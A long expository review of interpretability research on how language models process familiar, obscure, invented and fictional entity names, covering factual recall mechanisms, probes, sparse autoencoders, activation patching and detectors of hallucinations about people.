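# How language models register known and unknown entities

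## How a language model reads the name of an entity

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large body of text. In the process it learns facts about people, places, works and things, many of which it can state on request. It often answers questions fluently even when they concern names that appeared rarely or never in its training text. Researchers have examined how such models process familiar and unfamiliar names internally. They mainly found that a model's early layers add much more information to the internal representation of a famous name than to that of an obscure or made-up one, and that the model's internal state indicates whether the name is familiar in a way researchers can read.

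In this literature, an entity is the named person, place, work or thing that a prompt asks about. For example, somebody might ask a model "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" and then ask the same question about Wilson Brown, a name that *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses for a player who does not exist. The questions differ only in the name, but the right answer to the first is "basketball" and the right answer to the second is something like "I don't know of him". Whatever makes a model treat them differently has to happen between reading the name and producing the first word of the answer.

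### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. "Michael Jordan" is two tokens, and rarer names tend to break into more. The last token of a name, here "Jordan", is the entity token. Most studies take their measurements there because each position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model has no access to "Jordan" at "Michael", so "Jordan" is the first position where it can combine the two and distinguish the person from the country.

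Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table, the embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2 the list has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. No layer replaces the vector. Each computes two updates and adds them:

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention heads, and m(ℓ) comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, or the hidden state. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, their survey of interpretability methods, that the additions let researchers break a prediction down into the contributions of single components. Much of the evidence comes from leaving out a contribution and seeing what changes.

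Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at every position it may draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head applies a linear transformation to the contents of those positions, sums the results in proportion to the weights, and adds the sum to the receiving position. At the end of the example question, a head can put most of its weight on "Jordan" and add information from that position to the final one.

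An MLP layer works at one position at a time and uses two matrices:

m = W_out σ(W_in x)

The matrix W_in compares the current vector with thousands of stored patterns, the nonlinear function σ lets the matching ones through, and W_out adds a particular vector for each match. A neuron is one pattern together with its output. Many researchers therefore describe MLP layers as a memory that is looked up by pattern. If the vector looks like "Michael" followed by "Jordan", the layers add information associated with him. The lookup has to respond to the combination of names, because a model should associate both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball without making that association for a Michael Duncan. The memory presumably has no entry for Wilson Brown, but the layers still add something because other patterns will partly match.

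After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. A base model has only learned to continue text in this way. A chat model is trained further to act as an assistant, often with examples of declining to answer a question for lack of information. This behaviour is called knowledge refusal, to distinguish it from refusing harmful requests.

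### Three steps from name to answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) put forward the account of factual recall that most later work starts from. In the example, early MLP layers add many facts about Michael Jordan to the token "Jordan", a step called enrichment. Information from the rest of the question, which asks for a sport, moves to the final position. Attention heads in the upper layers then use that information to select "basketball" from the facts stored at "Jordan", a step called attribute extraction.

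Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 unfinished factual sentences each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They kept only sentences that the model completed correctly, so their account describes successful recall and does not cover cases like Wilson Brown.

To see what an entity token holds, they used the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. The lens takes a vector x from the middle of the network and treats it as if it had come out of the last layer:

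p = softmax(x W_U)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. What comes out is a ranking of the tokens towards which the vector leans. For the quarterback Joe Montana, layer 22 of GPT-J gave "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired" among the top tokens. To put a number on this, Geva and colleagues took the top 50 tokens and counted how many also occur, common words aside, in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the entity token this attributes rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. The bare name does not account for it. When they averaged the starting vectors of a subject's tokens (Piet, ro, Men and nea, for the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea), the rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Setting the updates of early MLP layers to zero, ten layers at a time, cut the rate in GPT-2 by about 88%, while the same treatment of attention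 cut it by less than 30%.

The lens shows only part of what a vector contains, as *interpreting GPT* points out. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) documents models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on which it fails to give plausible predictions. Part of the problem is that a model may encode the same feature differently at different depths, so an early layer may hold plenty of information even when the lens's output looks like nonsense. Geva and colleagues accept that this affects early layers but doubt that it explains the whole increase, because the rate still rises in the last few layers, where the lens is most accurate.

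Geva and colleagues tested how information moves to the final position by blocking its attention to other positions over a window of several layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops at earlier layers. They therefore infer that information about the relation reaches the final position before the subject's attribute does.

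To study extraction, they read the attention updates at the final position through the lens. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one layer's update. That answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched representation of the subject, so the heads select it rather than pass along the top-ranked token. When the upper layers received an early, unenriched version of the subject, extraction fell by up to half. This account is incomplete, however. MLP layers at the final position also produced the answer in 31.3% of queries, and in 30.2% of the GPT-2 extractions a head's own weights linked the subject and attribute, so part of the knowledge is stored in attention rather than in the early MLPs.

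Work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team shows most clearly how a model combines the pieces of a name before the lookup. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. Layers 0 and 1 gather the name's tokens at the last one and do little more than place them side by side. MLP layers 2 to 6 then look up the sport. After layer 6, a linear classifier could identify which of three sports the athlete played from the name's last token about 90% of the time. When the team gave the model the names alone, the sport could still be read, only slightly less accurately, so enrichment seems to happen because the name appears, whatever the prompt goes on to ask. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar order in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Restoring layer-0 attention at the subject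 recovered 0.24 of the effect on the answer, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.78, and restoring both recovered 0.94.

The broad outline from GPT-2 and GPT-J also holds in newer models, though the details are more complicated. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) traces recall in all the language models tested to the same two places, early layers at the entity tokens and middle-to-late layers at the last position. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the entity's representation at successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, starting from the embeddings, until the model gave the right answer. On average, the model needed no further processing of the entity after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. The processing up to that point used several layers, often with gaps between them.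 In about 80% of cases, the researchers could make the model retrieve the same fact through a second, deeper set of layers, but they could not tell whether a model ever uses this second route without intervention.

When Hochman and colleagues gave Llama's upper layers only the finished representation of the entity, the model answered correctly in about 56% of cases. In the others, a correct answer also required earlier versions of that representation. This result is a reason to be careful with any study that samples a single layer.

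Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, described a much more compact mechanism. For each of 200 popular entities, they looked for the one MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5, and misspellings and acronyms mostly activated the same neuron as the standard name. Reversing the neuron's activation damaged recall of that entity, and not of others, in 131 of the 200 cases. This is compatible with the findings of Hochman and colleagues if the neuron triggers slower processing across several layers. But the effect was weaker in the other six models, and obscure entities may not have neurons of their own.

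Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several independent mechanisms each add to the score of the correct attribute. Google DeepMind's team suspects that one of these contributions comes from the prompt alone, which raises the scores of all sports once it is clear that a sport must follow. If so, the model can rate "basketball" as a likely answer for a player like Wilson Brown even if it has loaded nothing about him.

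### Known, obscure, invented and fictional entities

An obscure entity is real but rare in the training data, such as a player with a handful of professional games. An invented entity is a name that researchers made up, such as Wilson Brown, "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" in the study by Ferrando and colleagues. A fictional entity comes from a story and may be very famous. Iron Man does not exist, yet Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2's representation of the name favoured words such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Comparing famous real people with invented ones therefore cannot separate the effect of existence from the effect of familiarity.

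A known entity is one about which the model can state facts. This label is the hardest to define because it describes the model rather than the world, so researchers have to choose a test. Ferrando and colleagues asked for several attributes of each player, film, city and song. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they excluded the rest. They acknowledge that a model can guess an attribute of an entity it doesn't know, or get the chosen attributes wrong for one it does know. Google DeepMind's team asked only for each athlete's sport and counted the athlete as known if the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability. With three sports to choose from, blind guessing would be right for about 333 of 1,000 athletes the model knows nothing about, so the team used the threshold to exclude lucky guesses.

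Other studies label entities as known if they are famous, though a model may know little about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests Polish-language models on famous, obscure and invented athletes. Under strict marking, the model with 1.5 billion parameters got 0 of 42 right on the famous group, and the one with 11 billion got 19. Many of those "known" athletes might well have counted as unknown under the test used by Ferrando and colleagues. Two papers can therefore use "known entities" to mean rather different sets, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing which test produced the label.

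### Instruments and measures

The classifier that read athletes' sports in Pythia is a linear probe. To build one for familiarity, researchers collect hidden states at the entity tokens of many names, label each name as known or unknown, and fit a weight vector w and an offset b:

P(known | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

They then test the probe on names it was not trained on. Probes take little compute, so one can train a probe at every layer to find out where a property becomes readable. Zhang and colleagues stress that successful decoding shows that the information is present but doesn't show whether the model uses it. A probe may also separate the two lists of names by some accidental difference between them.

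Sparse autoencoders need no labels. The motive for them is that a model seems to represent more properties than it has neurons, so that single neurons respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock, typically 16 to 128 times as many as the hidden state has entries. In the version that Ferrando and colleagues used, it computes

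a = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so most of the activations a₁, a₂ and so on are zero. Training penalises poor reconstruction and a large number of active units. Each unit, with its activation and its direction d, is called a latent. Researchers work out what a latent responds to after training. Ferrando and colleagues found some latents that are active almost exclusively on known names and others that are active almost exclusively on unknown ones. The reconstruction always leaves a remainder, and Zhang and colleagues note that broad, frequent features can crowd out narrow, rare ones during training. This is a drawback when studying obscure names.

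Steering means changing the hidden state during a run and watching the behaviour:

x′ = x + αd

The direction d may come from a latent, or from subtracting the average hidden state of unknown names from that of known ones, and α sets its strength. If adding an "unknown" direction at the token "Jordan" makes the model profess ignorance of Michael Jordan, that direction can evidently affect refusal. The result is weaker evidence if α pushes the feature far beyond the values it takes on ordinary inputs, since a large enough change can produce effects that never occur otherwise.

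Activation patching avoids part of that problem by using only states that the model itself has produced. One runs the Michael Jordan question and stores the vector at the entity token in some layer. Then one runs the Wilson Brown question, swaps in the stored vector at the same place, and lets the computation continue. With L for the logit of "basketball" minus that of another sport, the usual score is

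recovered = (L_patched − L_Brown) / (L_Jordan − L_Brown)

A score of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the Jordan result. A high score shows where something that matters for the answer is located. Patching the whole vector transfers both the sport and the signal that the name is familiar, so the score doesn't show which of them had the effect.

Two statistics appear throughout. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings of the same items agree, such as rankings of entities by familiarity score and by popularity. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders.

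Researchers can use these tools to test whether a familiarity signal exists, what it tracks, and whether the model uses it. The easiest to establish is that the signal exists, which requires a measurement of the hidden state that can sort names by familiarity, including names it was not fitted on. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* reports that the spread of activations separated famous from obscure real athletes with an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00.

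It is harder to determine what such a signal tracks, because Michael Jordan and Wilson Brown differ in so many ways. Jordan is famous, his name appears constantly in training text, and the model can state facts about him. An invented name may also be an unusual string of tokens. Any of these differences could produce a high AUROC, and only comparisons that hold some of them fixed can tell them apart. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) examines whether familiarity is binary or graded, and whether the model uses the signal. A probe cannot settle the second question, however accurate it is, because the signal could be present in the residual stream at "Brown" while no later layer reads it and the model goes on to name a sport.

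## How much the model adds to known and unknown subjects

If early layers look up facts about a name, they should retrieve less for Wilson Brown than for Michael Jordan. Researchers have tested this by asking models thousands of factual questions and comparing how they process the subject's tokens when they answer correctly and when they answer incorrectly. Most of the evidence comes from observing ordinary runs, and researchers intervene mainly to sort the errors or check where they arise.

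### Errors that start at the name

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, asked which step of recall fails when a model gives a fluent but false answer. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, all small and old models by now, on about 80,000 unfinished sentences such as "The headquarter of Strait Shipping is located in". The sentences came from ParaRel, a collection of factual queries in many phrasings. The researchers dropped queries for which none of the model's 50 most probable tokens was capitalised, and counted an answer as correct if the most probable capitalised token began the true answer. Llama-2 got 49.7% of the remaining queries right, Pythia 24.8% and GPT-J 26.6%.

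They then applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP layer at the entity token and recorded the best rank the true answer reached in any layer. If it never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, they classed the error as an enrichment failure. The threshold is rank 320 for Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and rank 502 for Pythia and GPT-J. For example, if Llama-2 gets the headquarters of Strait Shipping wrong and "Wellington" reaches rank 410 at best, the error is an enrichment failure. If "Wellington" had reached rank 300 in even one layer, the error would count as an extraction failure, because the model had apparently retrieved the city but not selected it. When the models answered correctly, the answer passed the threshold in the vast majority of cases.

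By this rule, enrichment failures made up 22.1% of errors in Llama-2, 30.2% in Pythia and 67.3% in GPT-J. In one enrichment failure, Llama-2 continued "Mantecadas, that was created in" with "Japan", although mantecadas are Spanish, and the lens showed little trace of Spain at the name. Llama-2 also answered that the musician Darrell Nulisch comes from Chicago, while the dataset lists Dallas. That error was an extraction failure. The labels are noisy, however. One published example of an extraction failure is the answer "Russia" for Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace. The dataset lists Germany, but Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right.

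Yu and colleagues did not compare how often the subjects of enrichment and extraction failures appear in training data, but they did compare starting vectors from the embedding matrix. The inner product between the vectors of the subject and the true answer averaged 0.47 for enrichment failures and 1.17 for extraction failures. The inner product with the model's wrong answer averaged 0.81 and 1.69, respectively. Subjects of enrichment failures thus had weaker ties to both answers, which fits the idea that the model knows little about them. The researchers also write that models are less certain when enrichment fails, but the output entropy they report was lower for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76), and lower entropy means greater certainty.

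Information may be present even if it ranks poorly in the lens. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens works badly on early layers, and they applied it to one MLP output at a time. Attention heads read the running sum, in which several weak contributions to "Wellington" could add up. A head can also supply part of the link between subject and attribute from its own weights. Even the correct answers that Geva and colleagues studied in GPT-2 ranked about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject, outside the top 1% of the vocabulary. The test also covers only one fact. A model may add plenty of information about Strait Shipping, such as that it runs ferries, and still lack the city of its headquarters.

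The test can also err in the other direction, because taking the best of 32 layers gives every token many chances. If ranks were random and independent from layer to layer, a token would reach the top 1% somewhere with probability

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28

Ranks in neighbouring layers surely resemble each other, which lowers this figure. But many of the true answers are names of countries and languages, which may rank high for almost any subject. Some "extraction failures" may therefore involve subjects the model has almost no information about.

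These doubts matter most for the comparison between models. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment failures because it lacks general world knowledge. But GPT-J answered slightly more of its queries correctly than Pythia did, so it seems unlikely to know so much less about the subjects. The filter left different sets of queries for the two models, 32,477 for GPT-J and 41,387 for Pythia, which may explain some of the gap. The lens may also suit GPT-J's MLP outputs less well.

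The researchers checked their division with a form of activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They measured how strongly the model preferred its wrong answer:

y = log( p(wrong answer) / p(true answer) )

They then added random noise to the subject's starting vector and kept the noise samples that lowered y. They estimated how much each component contributed to the error by swapping its output between the noisy and ordinary runs, one component at a time. Lower MLP layers at the subject contributed most to enrichment failures, while upper attention layers at the final position contributed most to extraction failures. So the two groups of errors do arise in different places, even though the groups were defined using the lens.

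The check is weaker evidence about what the model knows. On average the noise lowered y from 11.7 to 2.3, which still leaves the wrong answer about ten times as likely as the true one. If noise makes "Spain" more likely after "Mantecadas", it does so by turning the name into a different vector that happens to raise the probability of "Spain", rather than by restoring a memory of the pastry.

### Attention to the name

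The information that MLP layers add at the subject matters only if attention heads move it to later positions. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) had already measured this transfer in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The largest of their ten datasets asks for the birth years of 13,631 basketball players, from Michael Jordan to the much less famous Gur Shelef. For each head, they recorded how much weight the final position gave to the player's name and how large a vector the head moved from there. The name's contribution was usually large when the model was right and small when it was wrong.

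Attention also varied with fame. As a rough measure of each player's popularity, the researchers used the number of site links the player has on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and they predicted that number from the attention weights. On held-out players, the predicted and actual counts had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. The researchers included only players with 15 or more links, because they saw less meaningful signal below that, so the result applies to fairly well-known players and not to invented ones.

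A linear probe using only attention weights predicted whether the model would give the right birth year with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.85. Popularity alone reached 0.74 to 0.77, and the model's probability for its own answer reached 0.82 to 0.91. Since the probe has no access to the vectors that the heads move, this suggests that heads attend less strongly to unfamiliar names, in addition to retrieving less information from them. A poorly enriched name may produce a key that matches the query badly, or the heads may respond to a separate familiarity signal. Observing ordinary runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

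Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that, for the player Kelly Oubre Jr., the model attended very little to "Jr." and mostly to "Oubre", so they took the highest value among all tokens of a name. Studies that read only the last token may underestimate how much the model has added to names like this one.

### False answers about well-known people

Weak attention to the subject did not explain every error. Sometimes the model drew on the name and still got the answer wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on such cases. In its example, a model wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, an error that reflects a real association between Obama and the city. If the model gives Portland as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston, there is probably no such association behind the answer.

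The researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, with 12,293 queries in all. To find out whether a false answer depended on the person, they ran the query again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens. They compared the original output distribution P with the blocked one, Q, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

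The sums run over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and grows as the two distributions become more different. They used the average divergence among correct answers as a threshold. They call false answers above it associated hallucinations and the others unassociated hallucinations. This report uses the terms associated errors and unassociated errors instead.

LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about one error in six was associated. The corresponding counts for Mistral were 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. The split between the two kinds of error depends on a fairly strict threshold. Some correct answers necessarily fall below the average for correct answers, so an error labelled unassociated may depend on the subject as much as many correct answers do.

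Cheang and colleagues found that much information flows from the subject to the final position for correct answers and associated errors, but little does for unassociated errors. As they point out, this is expected because they used attention to the subject to make the labels. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject or at the final position also had large effects on correct answers and associated errors, and smaller effects on unassociated errors. They treat these two results as independent confirmation.

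The result for the subject's states is less independent than they suggest. Each of their prompts ends with the name and the word "is", as in "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". Information stored at the name can reach the final position only through attention to the name. If blocking that attention barely changes the output, corrupting the states at the name will usually not change the output much either.

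The states at the final position show a similar pattern. At layer 25 of LLaMA, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5 among unassociated errors, compared with 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way.) The model also spread its probability more widely across possible names for unassociated errors. But if the subject contributes little, the rest of the prompt must determine most of the final state, and thousands of prompts share the same wording, which could explain why these states are similar.

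### The size of the representation

Measurements at the name itself are more informative, because the labelling never looked at the hidden states there. Cheang and colleagues took the norm, or length, of each vector,

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + …)

and averaged it over all tokens of a name and then over all names in a group. In layers 10 to 15 of LLaMA, the average for unassociated errors was about 0.95 of the average for correct answers. For associated errors the ratio stayed close to 1. This could have turned out differently. The model might, for example, have built equally strong representations for both kinds of error and ignored some of them later.

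A gap of 5% between averages is small, though, and doesn't show that the norm could sort individual names. The gap also may not come entirely from enrichment. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, reported a ratio of 0.96 for unassociated errors already at the first layer. That seems too early for much factual lookup, if LLaMA's first layers mainly gather the tokens of a name as Pythia's do. Rare names consist of more tokens, and less common ones, so tokenization may account for part of the difference.

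The proposed explanation for the smaller norm is that the MLP weights fit unfamiliar names less well. Cheang and colleagues took the vector that enters an MLP layer's output matrix, W_out, and calculated what share of its squared length lies in the directions the matrix amplifies most. A vector that lies mostly outside those directions produces a smaller update. At the layer with the largest gap in norms, this share was lower for unassociated errors than for associated ones in both models.

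The idea comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), which found that image classifiers produce internal vectors with smaller norms for rotated digits or noisy photographs than for images like those in training. The network's constant terms then dominate, and its output moves towards the best guess possible without the input. A language model may give a stereotyped answer about an unknown person for much the same reason. Cheang and colleagues also cite this work for the claim that entities which occur more often in training have larger norms. But the work measured distorted images, so the evidence for a link with frequency has to come from Cheang and colleagues' own data.

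They measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, which are at least independent of the model. In the least-viewed of their three popularity groups, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors. In the most-viewed group, the shares were 34%, 52% and 14%. The model made fewer mistakes about famous people, but a larger share of those mistakes (29%, compared with about 1%) were associated errors, which draw on what it has learned about the person.

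### What a detector can pick up

If hidden states mainly reflect how much the model has retrieved about a subject, a probe should easily detect unassociated errors and barely detect associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained probes to separate 1,000 correct answers from 1,000 errors of one kind and tested them on 200 of each, repeating this with five random splits. The table gives the average AUROC for LLaMA, along with two measures that don't need hidden states.

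| Signal | Correct answers against unassociated errors | Correct answers against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the final position to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the final position | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone detect unassociated errors nearly as well as a probe on the subject's hidden state, so much of what the probe picks up could be popularity. For associated errors, neither page views nor the answer's probability does better than guessing. A detector that compared five sampled answers for consistency also did worse on associated errors, scoring 0.62, compared with 0.84 on unassociated ones.

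The probes find a weak signal for associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.69. In the first version of the paper, the researchers wrote that these errors leave no internal cues. They now describe the cues as limited, which fits the result better. Even this weak signal may not reflect whether the answer is true. The prompts name the relation before the person, so the state at the subject can reflect whether the question is about a father or a birth date. If the model is worse at one of these, a probe can use the relation to predict errors without detecting anything about the particular answer.

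Much of the information about errors in a model's hidden states may also be available from its output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the information available from a model's output into one strong detector. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train LLaMA to decline to answer. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors, with each false answer replaced by a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new queries of the unassociated kind but only 28% of the associated kind, close to the 29.5% refusal rate for queries it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused 33% of new queries of that kind. This was one pass through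 a small dataset, and more training might have worked better. Still, it was evidently much easier to train the model to refuse questions about unfamiliar people than to refuse questions it would get wrong.

Weak enrichment is thus a fairly good sign that a subject is unfamiliar to the model. Strong enrichment means the model has learned many associations with the subject, but these can lead it to a wrong answer, such as Chicago, as easily as to the correct one, Honolulu.

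## Telling famous, obscure, invented and fictional names apart

Yu, Cheang and their colleagues sorted subjects by the answers a model gave and then examined how it had processed the names. Other researchers read the hidden state before the model answers and try to predict whether the entity is known or unknown to it. These predictions are often very accurate, but their interpretation depends on which names a study compares.

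### Predicting accuracy from the name alone

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, began this line of work with a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities). They gave a model only the words "This document describes" followed by a name. They took the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way up the model, rescaled each entry to run from 0 to 1 across subjects, and averaged the three vectors. KEEN has the same form as a linear probe for familiarity, but instead of a label such as "known" or "unknown", it is trained to predict the fraction of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, answers 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, a fraction of 0.67.

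The researchers took 3,472 real subjects from PopQA, a collection of questions about entities of widely varying popularity, and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each. They tested the probe on a fifth of the subjects, held out from training. In six models, from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA2 13B, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. The same kind of probe did somewhat worse on the output of the last attention layer (0.50 to 0.63) or the last MLP layer (0.49 to 0.59).

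A correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained, but some of that is noise in the target, which no probe could predict. If a model had an even chance of answering each of five independent questions correctly, its measured accuracy would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22.

KEEN also predicted how accurate a model's biographies were. Gottesman and Geva measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a generated biography into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Probes trained on these scores reached correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. Probes trained only on the question-answering data still reached about 0.6, so they had learned something more general than how to predict success on one set of questions. The predicted score fell as models hedged on more questions about a subject and rose after fine-tuning on text about that subject.

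It is less clear how much KEEN adds to knowing a subject's popularity. Wikipedia page views correlated with question-answering accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. However, page views are extremely uneven, and a few celebrities can distort a Pearson correlation. When the researchers used the logarithm of page views, the correlation with the accuracy of Vicuna 13B's biographies rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. They report that KEEN kept its lead in the other comparisons. Cheang and colleagues also found that page views detected errors about unfamiliar people nearly as well as a probe did.

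The probe's predictions may also depend partly on the type of entity named. In one version, Gottesman and Geva replaced the hidden states with the logit lens's scores for each token, to see which tokens mattered. Tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, while suffixes, abbreviations and numbers tended to lower it. Charlton Athletic and AC Milan scored high on "Players", and Pythia 12B answered 60% and 75% of the questions about them correctly, against an average of 35%. The researchers conclude that the model has clusters of knowledge about sport, politics and film, but questions about football clubs may just be easier to answer. Correlations within a single type of entity would help to separate these explanations.

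### Famous, obscure and invented names in Bielik

Gottesman and Geva used only real subjects, so their results don't show how a model represents a name that refers to nothing. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a July 2026 study by Grzegorz Brzezinka, also includes invented names. It tests four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain has 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. The famous athletes include the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and the invented ones have names like "Roman Lewandowicz". Brzezinka assigned names to the groups by fame, without first testing what the models could state about them.

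Each prompt asks in Polish who or what the entity is and requests a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka took the main measurements at the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the name, because a rare string can produce unusual activations at the name that are unrelated to knowledge.

The hypothesis was that retrieving a memory activates a few neurons strongly, while an unfamiliar name activates many neurons weakly. Let a be the vector of neuron activations inside one MLP layer. Each neuron's share of the total squared activation is

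pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

and the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is the sum of the squared shares:

IPR = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose a layer has four neurons with activations 3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the shares are 0.75 and three times 0.083, and the IPR is 0.58. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, here about 1.7. If all four activations were equal, the IPR would be 0.25 and the effective number 4. If only one neuron were active, both would be 1. The other dispersion measure is the entropy of the shares:

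S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + …)

Entropy rises as activity spreads out. With natural logarithms it is 0.84 for the uneven example and 1.39 for four equal activations. Neither measure needs labelled examples or a generated answer.

In every domain and model, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. Linear probes on the hidden state reached 0.99 to 1.00. The table shows the results for athletes, as ranges over the four models. The last column shows how well the number of tokens in a name alone separates the groups.

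| Athletes compared | Better dispersion measure | Linear probe | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.52–0.64 |

The comparison of famous and obscure athletes is the most informative because both groups are real. Its results were at least as strong as those from comparing famous and invented athletes, so the signal can't depend on a flaw in how Brzezinka made up names. Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart, as expected if the models have almost no information about either, but the scores were still well above 0.5. The models may have a little information about some of the obscure athletes, or the invented names may differ from real Polish names in ways that the models register.

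These are the best results over all layers and, for dispersion, over both measures, so the search inflates them somewhat. To estimate the inflation, Brzezinka ran the same search on shuffled labels, and 95% of the dispersion results fell below about 0.71. When Brzezinka chose the layer and measure using half of the names and tested them on the other half, dispersion still averaged 0.93 to 0.97. The separation is real, but no particular layer seems to matter much. Before computing the measures, Brzezinka clipped the largest 1% of activations, since a few huge values that hardly depend on the input could otherwise dominate them. Clipping 5% instead lowered the entropy result at layer 22 of the smallest model to 0.51, which is chance level, although the best layer still reached 0.91.

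The results also support the original hypothesis less than they might seem to, because Brzezinka reports the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC for each comparison. A high value therefore shows that activity is distributed differently for famous and invented names, but not which group's activity is more concentrated.

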